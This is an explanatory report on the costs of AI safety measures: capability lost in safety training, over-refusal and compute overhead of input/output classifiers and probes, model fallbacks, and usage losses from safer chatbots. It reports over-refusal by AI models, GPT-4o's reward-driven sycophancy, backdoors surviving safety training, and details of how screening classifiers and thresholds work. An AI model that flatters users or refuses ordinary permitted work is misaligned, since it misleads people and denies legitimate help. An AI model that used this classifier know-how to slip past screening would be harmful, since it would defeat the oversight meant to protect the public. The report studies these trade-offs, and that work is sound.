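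Developers can also work on safety during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some models, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. They then tested the models on thousands of scenarios with one good and one bad option, such as whether to make a successor secretly loyal to itself.

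The extra documents cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. On scenarios from textbooks, which the documents had not covered, the share fell from 40% to 6%. The benefit lasted through later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When the researchers also prompted the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the models trained with the extra documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the others.

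The average score on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points, which Tice and colleagues call a minimal tax. The original average was only 49%, so a 4-point drop is about a twelfth of the score. Some of the drop may also be chance. Each training run used roughly 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary. A cheaper version, which added the documents only at the very end of pretraining, worked almost as well and lost about 2 points.

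### A cost that depends on the user's language

A model can keep its test scores and still become less useful, because ordinary tests rarely touch on sensitive subjects. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used harmless questions that sound dangerous. They compared four open models with altered copies that had mostly stopped refusing. Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful, and the "safety cost" was the share of comparisons that the altered copy won. When the AI judge and a native speaker both picked a winner, they agreed about nine times in ten.

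The researchers then compared five other languages with English. The average safety cost in those languages was 19.3 points higher than in English for Google's Gemma-3 and 10.9 points higher for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The difference was only 0.6 points for Meta's Llama-3.3, and for Alibaba's Qwen3 the cost was 10.3 points lower. Yoon and colleagues write that people using other languages "consistently" bear a higher cost, but this is clearly true for only two of the four models.

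For those two models, the gap narrowed to 13.3 and 8.0 points when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. On everyday questions, it fell to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5. So a Korean speaker asking about a recipe would probably notice little difference, but one asking about medicines might get a less informative answer than an English speaker would. Outright refusals explain only part of the gap.

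These figures show a gap between languages rather than a net loss. Across Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.3, the models with their safeguards intact won about 59% of comparisons in Chinese, Korean and Thai against copies with the refusals removed. That is weak evidence that the safeguards made the models more helpful, because removing the refusals may have damaged the copies in other ways.

### Comparing models that are equally safe

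*SAVeR²* gives the usual definition of the tax in mathematical form. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

and the model has paid a tax whenever Δ is negative. The formula does not include how safe the model became, so useless training that changed nothing would have a tax of zero.

Comparing how much capability models lose is misleading when the resulting safety differs. Qwen3's safeguards reduced its capability only slightly outside English, but Yoon and colleagues found that they often failed to engage there. SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's scores by an average of 7 points and DirectRefusal lowered them by 31, but only DirectRefusal stopped nearly all the harmful answers.

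Canale proposes choosing a level of safety first and then measuring how much capability a model loses in reaching it, separately for each risk. Suppose the target is at most 10% harmful answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training with DirectRefusal brings all three models within the target and lowers their GPQA scores by 15 to 23 points. Training with SafeChain leaves all three above 10%, so the experiments don't show how much capability they would lose by reaching the target that way. A developer would have to keep training with SafeChain until harmful answers fell to 10%, if they ever did, and then measure the loss.

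The developer has to choose a test of safety. Xie and colleagues' R1-ACT models averaged 98.4% on three safety tests, but gave harmful answers to 40% of the questions in a fourth.

So far, Canale has measured the effort needed to reach a target instead of the capability lost. In public data on small models that classify text, the computing needed to bring successful attacks below 10% grew as the 0.6 power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed only about four times as much. In Canale's pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, correcting false answers took about the same computing at every size. But when Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, general safety training failed to remove it at four of the five sizes, a failure that an average across these risks would hide.

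### Will the tax last?

Some researchers expect a lasting trade-off. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe the loss of capability as inevitable, although they think better methods can make it small. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable in highly capable AI. Measurements on reasoning models partly support this view, because Xie and colleagues' models still lost 9 to 16 points after the repair. But this evidence comes mostly from refusal training on small open models.

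Others think alignment can make a model more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, argues that the tax may be below zero. The best evidence for this comes from training models to follow instructions. A model that has only been pretrained continues a text instead of trying to help, so it is hard to use. Leike reported that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. He acknowledged that this comparison left out content restrictions, which might have their own tax.

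Both views can be correct, because they concern different kinds of safety work. Teaching a model what its users want makes it more useful, while teaching it to withhold dangerous answers also makes it withhold some harmless ones. The work of Xie and colleagues suggests that better training can remove much of the damage to mathematics and science. The loss on borderline questions will probably be harder to remove, because no model can always tell a chemistry student from a poisoner. Even when other safeguards leave the model's abilities unchanged, waiting for a person to approve each action slows the system down, and filters and monitors use computing power.

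### What would a two-point ceiling mean?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, advises developers to stop the reinforcement learning stage of alignment when the loss of capability passes an acceptable threshold, "typically 2–5% MMLU regression". MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects. A developer following this rule would stop training even if the model was still unsafe. The guide cites no evidence for the range, and it is unclear whether 2% means two percentage points or 2% of the model's earlier score.

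Which models pass a limit on lost capability can depend on the test. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model that saw the extra documents throughout pretraining lost 2 points on MMLU and 4 on the average of seven tests. The models that saw them only near the end lost 6 points on MMLU and 2 on the average. A limit of 5 points lost on MMLU would allow only the first model, while a limit of 3 points lost on the average would allow only the others.

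The measured loss of capability depends as much on the baseline. With restated DirectRefusal examples, Xie and colleagues' model scored 9 points lower than the reasoning model they started with, but more than 8 points higher than the ordinary model that others had trained to reason. A customer upgrading from the ordinary model would therefore see an improvement. The reasoning training had also halved the ordinary model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 57.4% to 28.7%, though this may partly reflect a limit on the length of answers. A developer that accepts such losses from reasoning training but caps them for safety training holds safety to a stricter standard.

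Many tests are also too small to check a two-point ceiling. The version of GPQA that Xie and colleagues used has 198 questions, so two points is about four questions, and the margin of error on a score near 59% is about seven points either way. Giving both versions of a model the same questions helps, but if 20 answers change, the margin on the difference is still more than four points, so a safeguard that didn't reduce capability would usually fail under a non-inferiority rule. MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, has a margin of less than one point.

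*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, meaning that the best models' scores bunch together. On a saturated benchmark, a real loss of ability might barely change a model's score.

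Few people would notice a real loss of two percentage points while chatting with a model. If the loss were spread evenly, someone who asked 50 questions would get one more wrong answer on average. Buyers who compare published scores might notice it sooner. Small losses matter most when a model works alone on a long task where every step must succeed. If its success rate on each step falls from 99% to 98%, its chance of finishing a 50-step task falls from about 61% to 36%. Developers of such systems would do better to limit the loss in completed tasks than the loss in exam scores.

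## What costs do AI labs accept in the safeguards they run?

Safety training changes a model before release, but other safeguards run every time somebody uses it. Separate programs screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and monitors check the model's internal activity. Some systems reason at length about whether a policy allows an answer, or pass risky questions to a weaker model. These safeguards use computing power, can delay answers, and block some harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. It has cut the computing overhead of its main safeguard to about 1%, but it accepted much more over-refusal when it released a more dangerous model.

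### Screening questions and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers, language models trained to estimate whether a text is harmful. The input classifier checks a question before Claude answers it. The output classifier checks the answer while Claude is writing it and updates its estimate after every token. If the estimate rises above a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. People can therefore read an answer as it appears, before the whole text has been checked.

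The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. An AI model writes many examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. Including allowed subjects trains the classifiers not to block everything that mentions chemistry, so they block fewer harmless requests.

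Anthropic first built a prototype safeguard that put protection ahead of cost. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. An improved version covering the same dangers refused 1.74%. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to Claude's refusal rate and increased computing use by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to less than 5%.

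Anthropic measured the 0.38-point increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals and has a margin of error of nearly 0.2 points. Sharma and colleagues brought the refusal rate down from 44% in an earlier version by lengthening the list of allowed subjects, resetting the thresholds and varying the training examples more. They reduced the computing needed by building the classifiers from a smaller Claude model.

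### Why false alarms outnumber attacks

A false-positive rate below 1% sounds small, but nearly everybody who uses a chatbot is harmless. Suppose an invented chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 is an attempt to get help with a weapon. That makes 100 attempts. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of everything else stops 95 attempts and about 50,000 harmless conversations. In general, the share of blocked conversations that are real attacks is

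pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all conversations that are attacks, t is the share of attacks that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate. Here the answer is about 0.19%, or one attack for every 526 harmless conversations.

Detecting every attempt would stop only five more a day, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would spare about 45,000 harmless conversations.

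If the lab can get that lower false-positive rate only by raising the threshold, and detection falls from 95% to 90% as a result, it spares 9,000 harmless conversations for each extra attack it lets through. A lab that accepts this tradeoff is implicitly judging that stopping one more attack doesn't justify interrupting 9,000 harmless conversations. That many interruptions are justified if the attack might lead to an epidemic, but not if the classifier only looks for rude jokes. So although most blocked conversations are harmless at any realistic rate of misuse, blocking them doesn't necessarily do more harm than the attacks would.

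Frequent users notice false alarms most. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 0.5% of conversations at random, someone who has 300 conversations a year has a 78% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. At a rate of 0.05%, the chance is 14%.

The costs of safeguards fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to work with biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 7% of the harmless sequences and 76% of the toxin sequences, and its difference from Sonnet on toxins could be due to chance. Much of Sonnet's over-refusal therefore seems to have added little protection. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused neither kind, so a lab that looked only at false alarms would rank it first.

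### Making the screening cheaper

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the computing and refusals added by the 2025 classifiers "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Their team at Anthropic set out to reduce both. It first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single one that judges each answer together with its question, which caught more attacks but used 50% more computing.

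The team then split the work into two stages. A small classifier screens everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. The first stage can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm there leads to a second look instead of a refusal. If the small classifier costs a third as much as the large one and passes on 10% of traffic, the cost compared with using the large one for everything is

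1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

Newer models and more efficient software brought further savings.

About 77% of the remaining computation came from the first stage, since it ran on every exchange. Reducing the large classifier's computation would have saved little, so Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe to build a first stage that needed almost no extra computation. As a model produces each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model has already computed the activations, so only the multiplication and addition are extra. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 3 model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some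 20,000 times as many.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines both scores for each escalated exchange.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
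| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

The savings do not seem to have weakened the protection, but the evidence that protection improved is weak. The last figure in the table is based on one weakness found in 198,000 attempts. Testers would have found about four at the first system's rate, and finding one or none would not have been very surprising.

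The fall in refusals also depends on the starting point. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% for the first system in the table. The final system refused slightly more than the two-stage system, so the last step may have saved computing but added a little over-refusal, though traffic may also have changed between the measurements. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, a difference that an average over all traffic largely hides.

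### Reasoning about each request

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, a model that reads a written policy alongside a piece of content and reasons step by step about whether the policy allows it. Staff can change the rules by editing the policy, which takes less time than retraining a classifier. But each check is more expensive than one by a classifier, because the model has to write out its reasoning.

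OpenAI reported that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. This added up to 19% to the computing used for everything else, close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added. The 16% is the top of a range, and OpenAI did not name the launches, so the typical share may be much lower. OpenAI did not describe the figure as a limit. It starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

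OpenAI saves computing power in the same way as Anthropic, by using small, fast classifiers to pick out content about subjects such as biology and self-harm for Safety Reasoner to review. To avoid delay, it sometimes runs the review while the user carries on, and steps in if the content is unsafe. This works better for harms that build up over a conversation than for dangerous instructions, which somebody can copy in seconds. OpenAI checks images and videos from its Sora 2 model step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time.

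Safeguards that use more computing do not always judge content better. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of its reasoning tool. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives scores for the two sizes of that version on two public tests of content moderation. The model with 20 billion parameters scored 82.9% and 79.9%, and the one with 120 billion scored 82.9% and 79.3%.

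### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose hacking and biology skills it considered too dangerous to offer without safeguards. When classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the system tells the user. Anthropic calls this a "fallback" and says it is a far better experience than a refusal.

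Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to stop, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that the earlier system refused, since one session can contain many queries. Even so, the new safeguards clearly affected far more people. Anthropic called them "stricter than would be ideal" and warned that they would frustrate some users.

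People working in the affected subjects lost most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests in which Fable 5's score on GPQA's science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as wrong. None of Huang and colleagues' models lost that much on GPQA from refusal training. A customer who received Opus 4.8's answer instead of a refusal would have lost less.

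A fallback moved the customer from Fable 5 to an Opus model, which cost half as much, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic offered software developers a credit so that text the system had already processed was billed at the reduced rate on the retry. In the chatbot, Anthropic explains, the conversation stayed on Opus until the user switched back, so one false alarm could also affect later replies.

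According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, Anthropic accepted a higher performance tax for some users to reduce the time-to-deployment tax for everyone. The choice also let Anthropic start selling the model sooner, so it does not show that the company was willing to give up revenue for safety.

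In the month before launch, Anthropic also moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people developing the cybersecurity safeguards. Business customers gave up some privacy, because Anthropic now required them to let it keep their traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks.

### When a safeguard falls short

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new classifier blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic said the method had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. If so, the change disrupted honest programmers'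 work while preventing little harm, though it helped to get the model back on sale. A company that counts only the revenue its safeguards cost would miss the nearly three weeks of sales lost to the suspension.

Anthropic also explained that it blocks some requests it believes are harmless because its classifiers have a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also interrupts more legitimate work. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers are not meant to block debugging or secure coding, but false alarms can still do so. The classifiers also block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" requests, such as looking for software flaws that other tools can already find.

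Another safeguard made Fable 5's answers worse, without notice, for users working on advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the company blog Hyrax (2026). Anthropic reasoned that a hidden safeguard is harder to probe, so it can be "targeted much more narrowly". After users criticised the safeguard, Anthropic made it visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. The hidden safeguard affected little traffic, but it damaged trust enough for Anthropic to accept more over-refusal in its place.

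In August 2026 the company reduced some of the false alarms by retraining the biology classifier with more detailed descriptions of harmless uses, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Everyday health questions now mostly reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which is now Claude Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that, for some users, its safeguards intervened about 85% less often per session on biology and medicine and about 60% less often on cybersecurity. Axios also reported that the founder of a firm that routes requests between AI models said users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch,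 though the safeguards still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic has also extended rerouting to other models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that some questions about developing advanced AI now go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. No model answers attempts to extract either model's internal reasoning.

### Which of these costs had a limit?

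No AI lab has published a ceiling on the revenue that its safeguards may cost. The nearest equivalents are Anthropic's limits on false positives, which cap mistaken refusals instead of lost revenue. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their chemical-weapons classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks without exceeding three of these limits. Two of the limits used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and the third used OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous.

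| Safeguard | Limit or target set in advance | Cost reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers (2025) | At most 0.5 points more refusals on WildChat conversations with several turns; at most 5% false positives on those with one turn; at most 5 points more on OR-Bench | 0.38 points more refusals on real traffic; 23.7% more computing |
| Anthropic's probe and classifier (2026) | Thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat | 0.05% of real traffic refused; about 1% more computing |
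| OpenAI's Safety Reasoner | None published | Up to 16% of total computing in some launches |
| Claude Fable 5's classifiers | None published | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |

Anthropic used these figures to tune classifiers, and neither paper describes Anthropic keeping a safeguard out of a product for exceeding them. Sharma and colleagues ask only that the overhead in computing and delay be "reasonable". Cunningham and colleagues refer to "stringent" constraints that a safeguard must meet to be deployed, but they also give no numbers. Anthropic therefore probably has stricter internal requirements than it has published, but outsiders can't tell whether they are fixed limits or matters of judgment.

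Fable 5 suggests that Anthropic uses judgment, rather than a fixed limit, to decide how much over-refusal to accept. Anthropic had spent a year reducing refusals to 0.05% of queries, then released a model whose safeguards interrupted up to 5% of sessions. A fixed limit near the earlier level would have forced it to weaken the safeguards or hold back the model. Anthropic accepted more over-refusal because it thought the danger was greater, as a company would if it weighed over-refusal against harm. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* predicts that Anthropic will keep this aggressive approach even as it reduces false alarms.

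A safeguard can stay within a limit on average refusals while blocking everyone in a small profession. If one conversation in a thousand comes from a professional biologist, a classifier could block all of them and add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. Researchers who tune a safeguard to ordinary chats therefore have little reason to fix this. A separate limit for each field would expose the problem, provided the lab had enough harmless examples from that field to test.

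Anthropic has started to apply different safeguards to different users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals safeguards that allow more biology work, and security professionals can apply to a similar scheme. Attackers should be rarer among verified users, so Anthropic can raise the threshold for blocking their requests and let fewer attacks through than if it raised the threshold for everyone. Honest people who cannot easily prove what they do, perhaps including students and independent researchers, can still have legitimate work blocked.

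## What happens when a safer chatbot is used less?

Classifiers that screen for weapons and hacking interrupt a small share of conversations, but a change to a chatbot's personality affects nearly all of them. People tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them and may come back to it more often. A safer chatbot may therefore be used less, so chatbot makers face much the same choice as TikTok and Facebook.

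### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the chatbot's flattery to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each and learns to write more answers like those that scored well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

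An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up a fifth of the total score, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it makes up half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than a third. OpenAI also found that each of its changes had looked beneficial when tested alone, so those tests had not revealed the problem.

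Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Users were also more likely to return to it each day, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Neither account gives the size of the increase.

OpenAI also has expert testers talk to each new model and judge how it behaves, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but the employees' account suggests that OpenAI had a much clearer warning. OpenAI's release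 process did not include a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because of the good A/B results, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the launch on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. Public ridicule and OpenAI's own monitoring seem to have been enough to force the decision, without action by a court or regulator.

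By withdrawing the update, OpenAI gave up whatever extra daily use it had brought. Neither account mentions a limit on that loss, and a strict limit could have made the withdrawal harder. For example, TikTok's rule that a safety tool must not reduce retention would have allowed OpenAI to release the flattering version but not to remove it.

The withdrawal also removed only some of the sycophancy, because OpenAI was willing to lose some use but not recent gains in capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones.

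OpenAI then changed its release process. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI committed to also blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even if it cannot measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers. These changes make good usage figures less likely to outweigh harms that are hard to measure. But OpenAI did not say how serious a problem has to be to stop a launch, so outsiders cannot check whether it follows the new policy.

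### Usage goals after a safer model

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. According to Futurism's *What Obsession?*, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after users complained.

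In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

This goal was a growth target, not a limit on losses from safety measures, but it could still discourage safeguards. If a safeguard reduced daily users by 1%, the rest of the company would have to raise them by about 6.1% to reach the same goal. However, the reported parts of the memo contain no instruction to weaken a safeguard, and OpenAI could make a cold-sounding model more pleasant without making it dangerous.

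OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company aims for "healthy engagement". She said the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. But people also returned more often to the flattering version, so a high return rate could reflect either usefulness or flattery. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That does not prove heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

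A company can avoid much of the trade-off by directing safeguards at the people who need them. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A safeguard that acted only in their conversations would barely affect the number of daily users, whereas a colder personality affects everyone. In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to identify users in distress more reliably. Altman then said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality.

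That reasoning depends on how well the model detects distress. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that tested GPT-5, praised the model's advice but said it could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Wong said OpenAI had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI later decided to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite renewed protests. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. OpenAI therefore stood to lose much less usage than when it brought the model back.

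### Companion chatbots for teenagers

In October 2025, Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18 by 25 November and limit those chats to two hours a day until then. SiliconANGLE (2025) put under-18s at about 10% of the app's 20 million users. The true share may have been higher, because the company relied on the ages users gave. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company had already lost much of its teenage audience because of earlier protections, such as filtered characters, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. He expected to lose more teenage users but gave no maximum.

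The decision followed pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). California had recently passed a law on how chatbots behave towards users, and US senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors the day before the announcement. Anand said in an interview published by Deccan Herald that the company would eventually have stopped these chats anyway. That may be true, but outside pressure probably determined the timing.

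Character.AI filed for bankruptcy a year later, on 12 October 2026, but its finances suggest that the ban was not to blame. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes a sworn declaration in which the new chief executive put monthly users at 12 million. That is 40% below the earlier 20 million, though the two figures may not be comparable. Yet monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, when total revenue was $5.3 million.

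The company was still losing $8–9 million a month, so its monthly costs were roughly $14 million. Computing made up 45% of costs, or more than $6 million, which exceeded the company's revenue. If most of that computing was used to run chats, the average user cost more to serve than they brought in. Teenagers probably paid less than adults, so the ban may have saved money, although losing users would have made the company less attractive to investors.

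*An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, according to the filings, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. The company plans to close the app unless a buyer wants to keep it running, and must complete a sale by 17 December 2026.

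Meta moved more slowly to restrict its companion chatbots. In January 2026 Reuters described internal messages that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. Safety staff had objected to chatbots that could have romantic and sexual conversations with minors. Employees wrote in 2024 that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said the documents showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Reuters did not report an estimate of how much the controls would reduce use, or a limit on how large a reduction Meta would accept.

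Meta restricted minors' use of its chatbots as pressure grew. In August 2025, after questions from Reuters, it removed passages from its internal rules that had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version with parental controls was ready, though they could still use its general AI assistant. The suspension probably cost Meta little, because it earns nearly all its money from advertising on its social networks.

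### What age checks cost Roblox

The best figures on lost business come from Roblox, where people chat with each other rather than with a chatbot. In 2025, Roblox warned investors that checking the ages of everyone who used chat "may negatively impact platform engagement in the short term" (Sherwood News, 2025).

Roblox first estimated the effect of the checks in its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published in February 2026, about a month after the worldwide launch. They had reduced growth in bookings by a low single-digit percentage, and growth in engagement somewhat more, because the lost hours came mostly from less engaged users. Roblox forecast 22–26% growth in bookings for 2026, already allowing for the expected effect of the checks. At the end of April it lowered the forecast to 8–12% and blamed its safety measures. Its shares fell by almost 22% before the market opened, according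 to Quartz.

A company with a 5% ceiling might well have approved the checks in February, then found in April that they had exceeded it. Roblox kept them and continued to increase the share of users who had completed one:

| Quarter | Daily users | Change in bookings from a year earlier | Daily users who had completed an age check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 151.5 million | +70% | Worldwide checks not yet launched |
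| Q4 2025 | 144 million | +63% | 45% (end of January) |
| Q1 2026 | 132 million | +43% | 51% |
| Q2 2026 | 123 million | +8% | 57% |
| Q3 2026 | 138 million | −12% | 64% |

The age checks explain only part of the decline. Roblox (2026) blamed weak second-quarter bookings mainly on players moving to games that earn less per hour, though it also said that chat was still below its level before the checks. Takahashi (2026) reported in *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls* that daily users recovered in the third quarter. But Russia had lifted a ban on Roblox in June, which probably helped. Mobilegamer.biz reported that Roblox expected another year-on-year fall in bookings, of 10–15%, in the fourth quarter.

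Roblox presented the checks as part of its plan for a safer platform, but it was also facing several child safety lawsuits. It set aside $57 million for settlements with states, about 6% of the roughly $950 million it cut from its bookings forecast, so those settlements alone don't explain why it accepted the loss. Losing access to whole countries would be more serious. The Russian ban alone reduced growth in daily users by about three percentage points in the second quarter.

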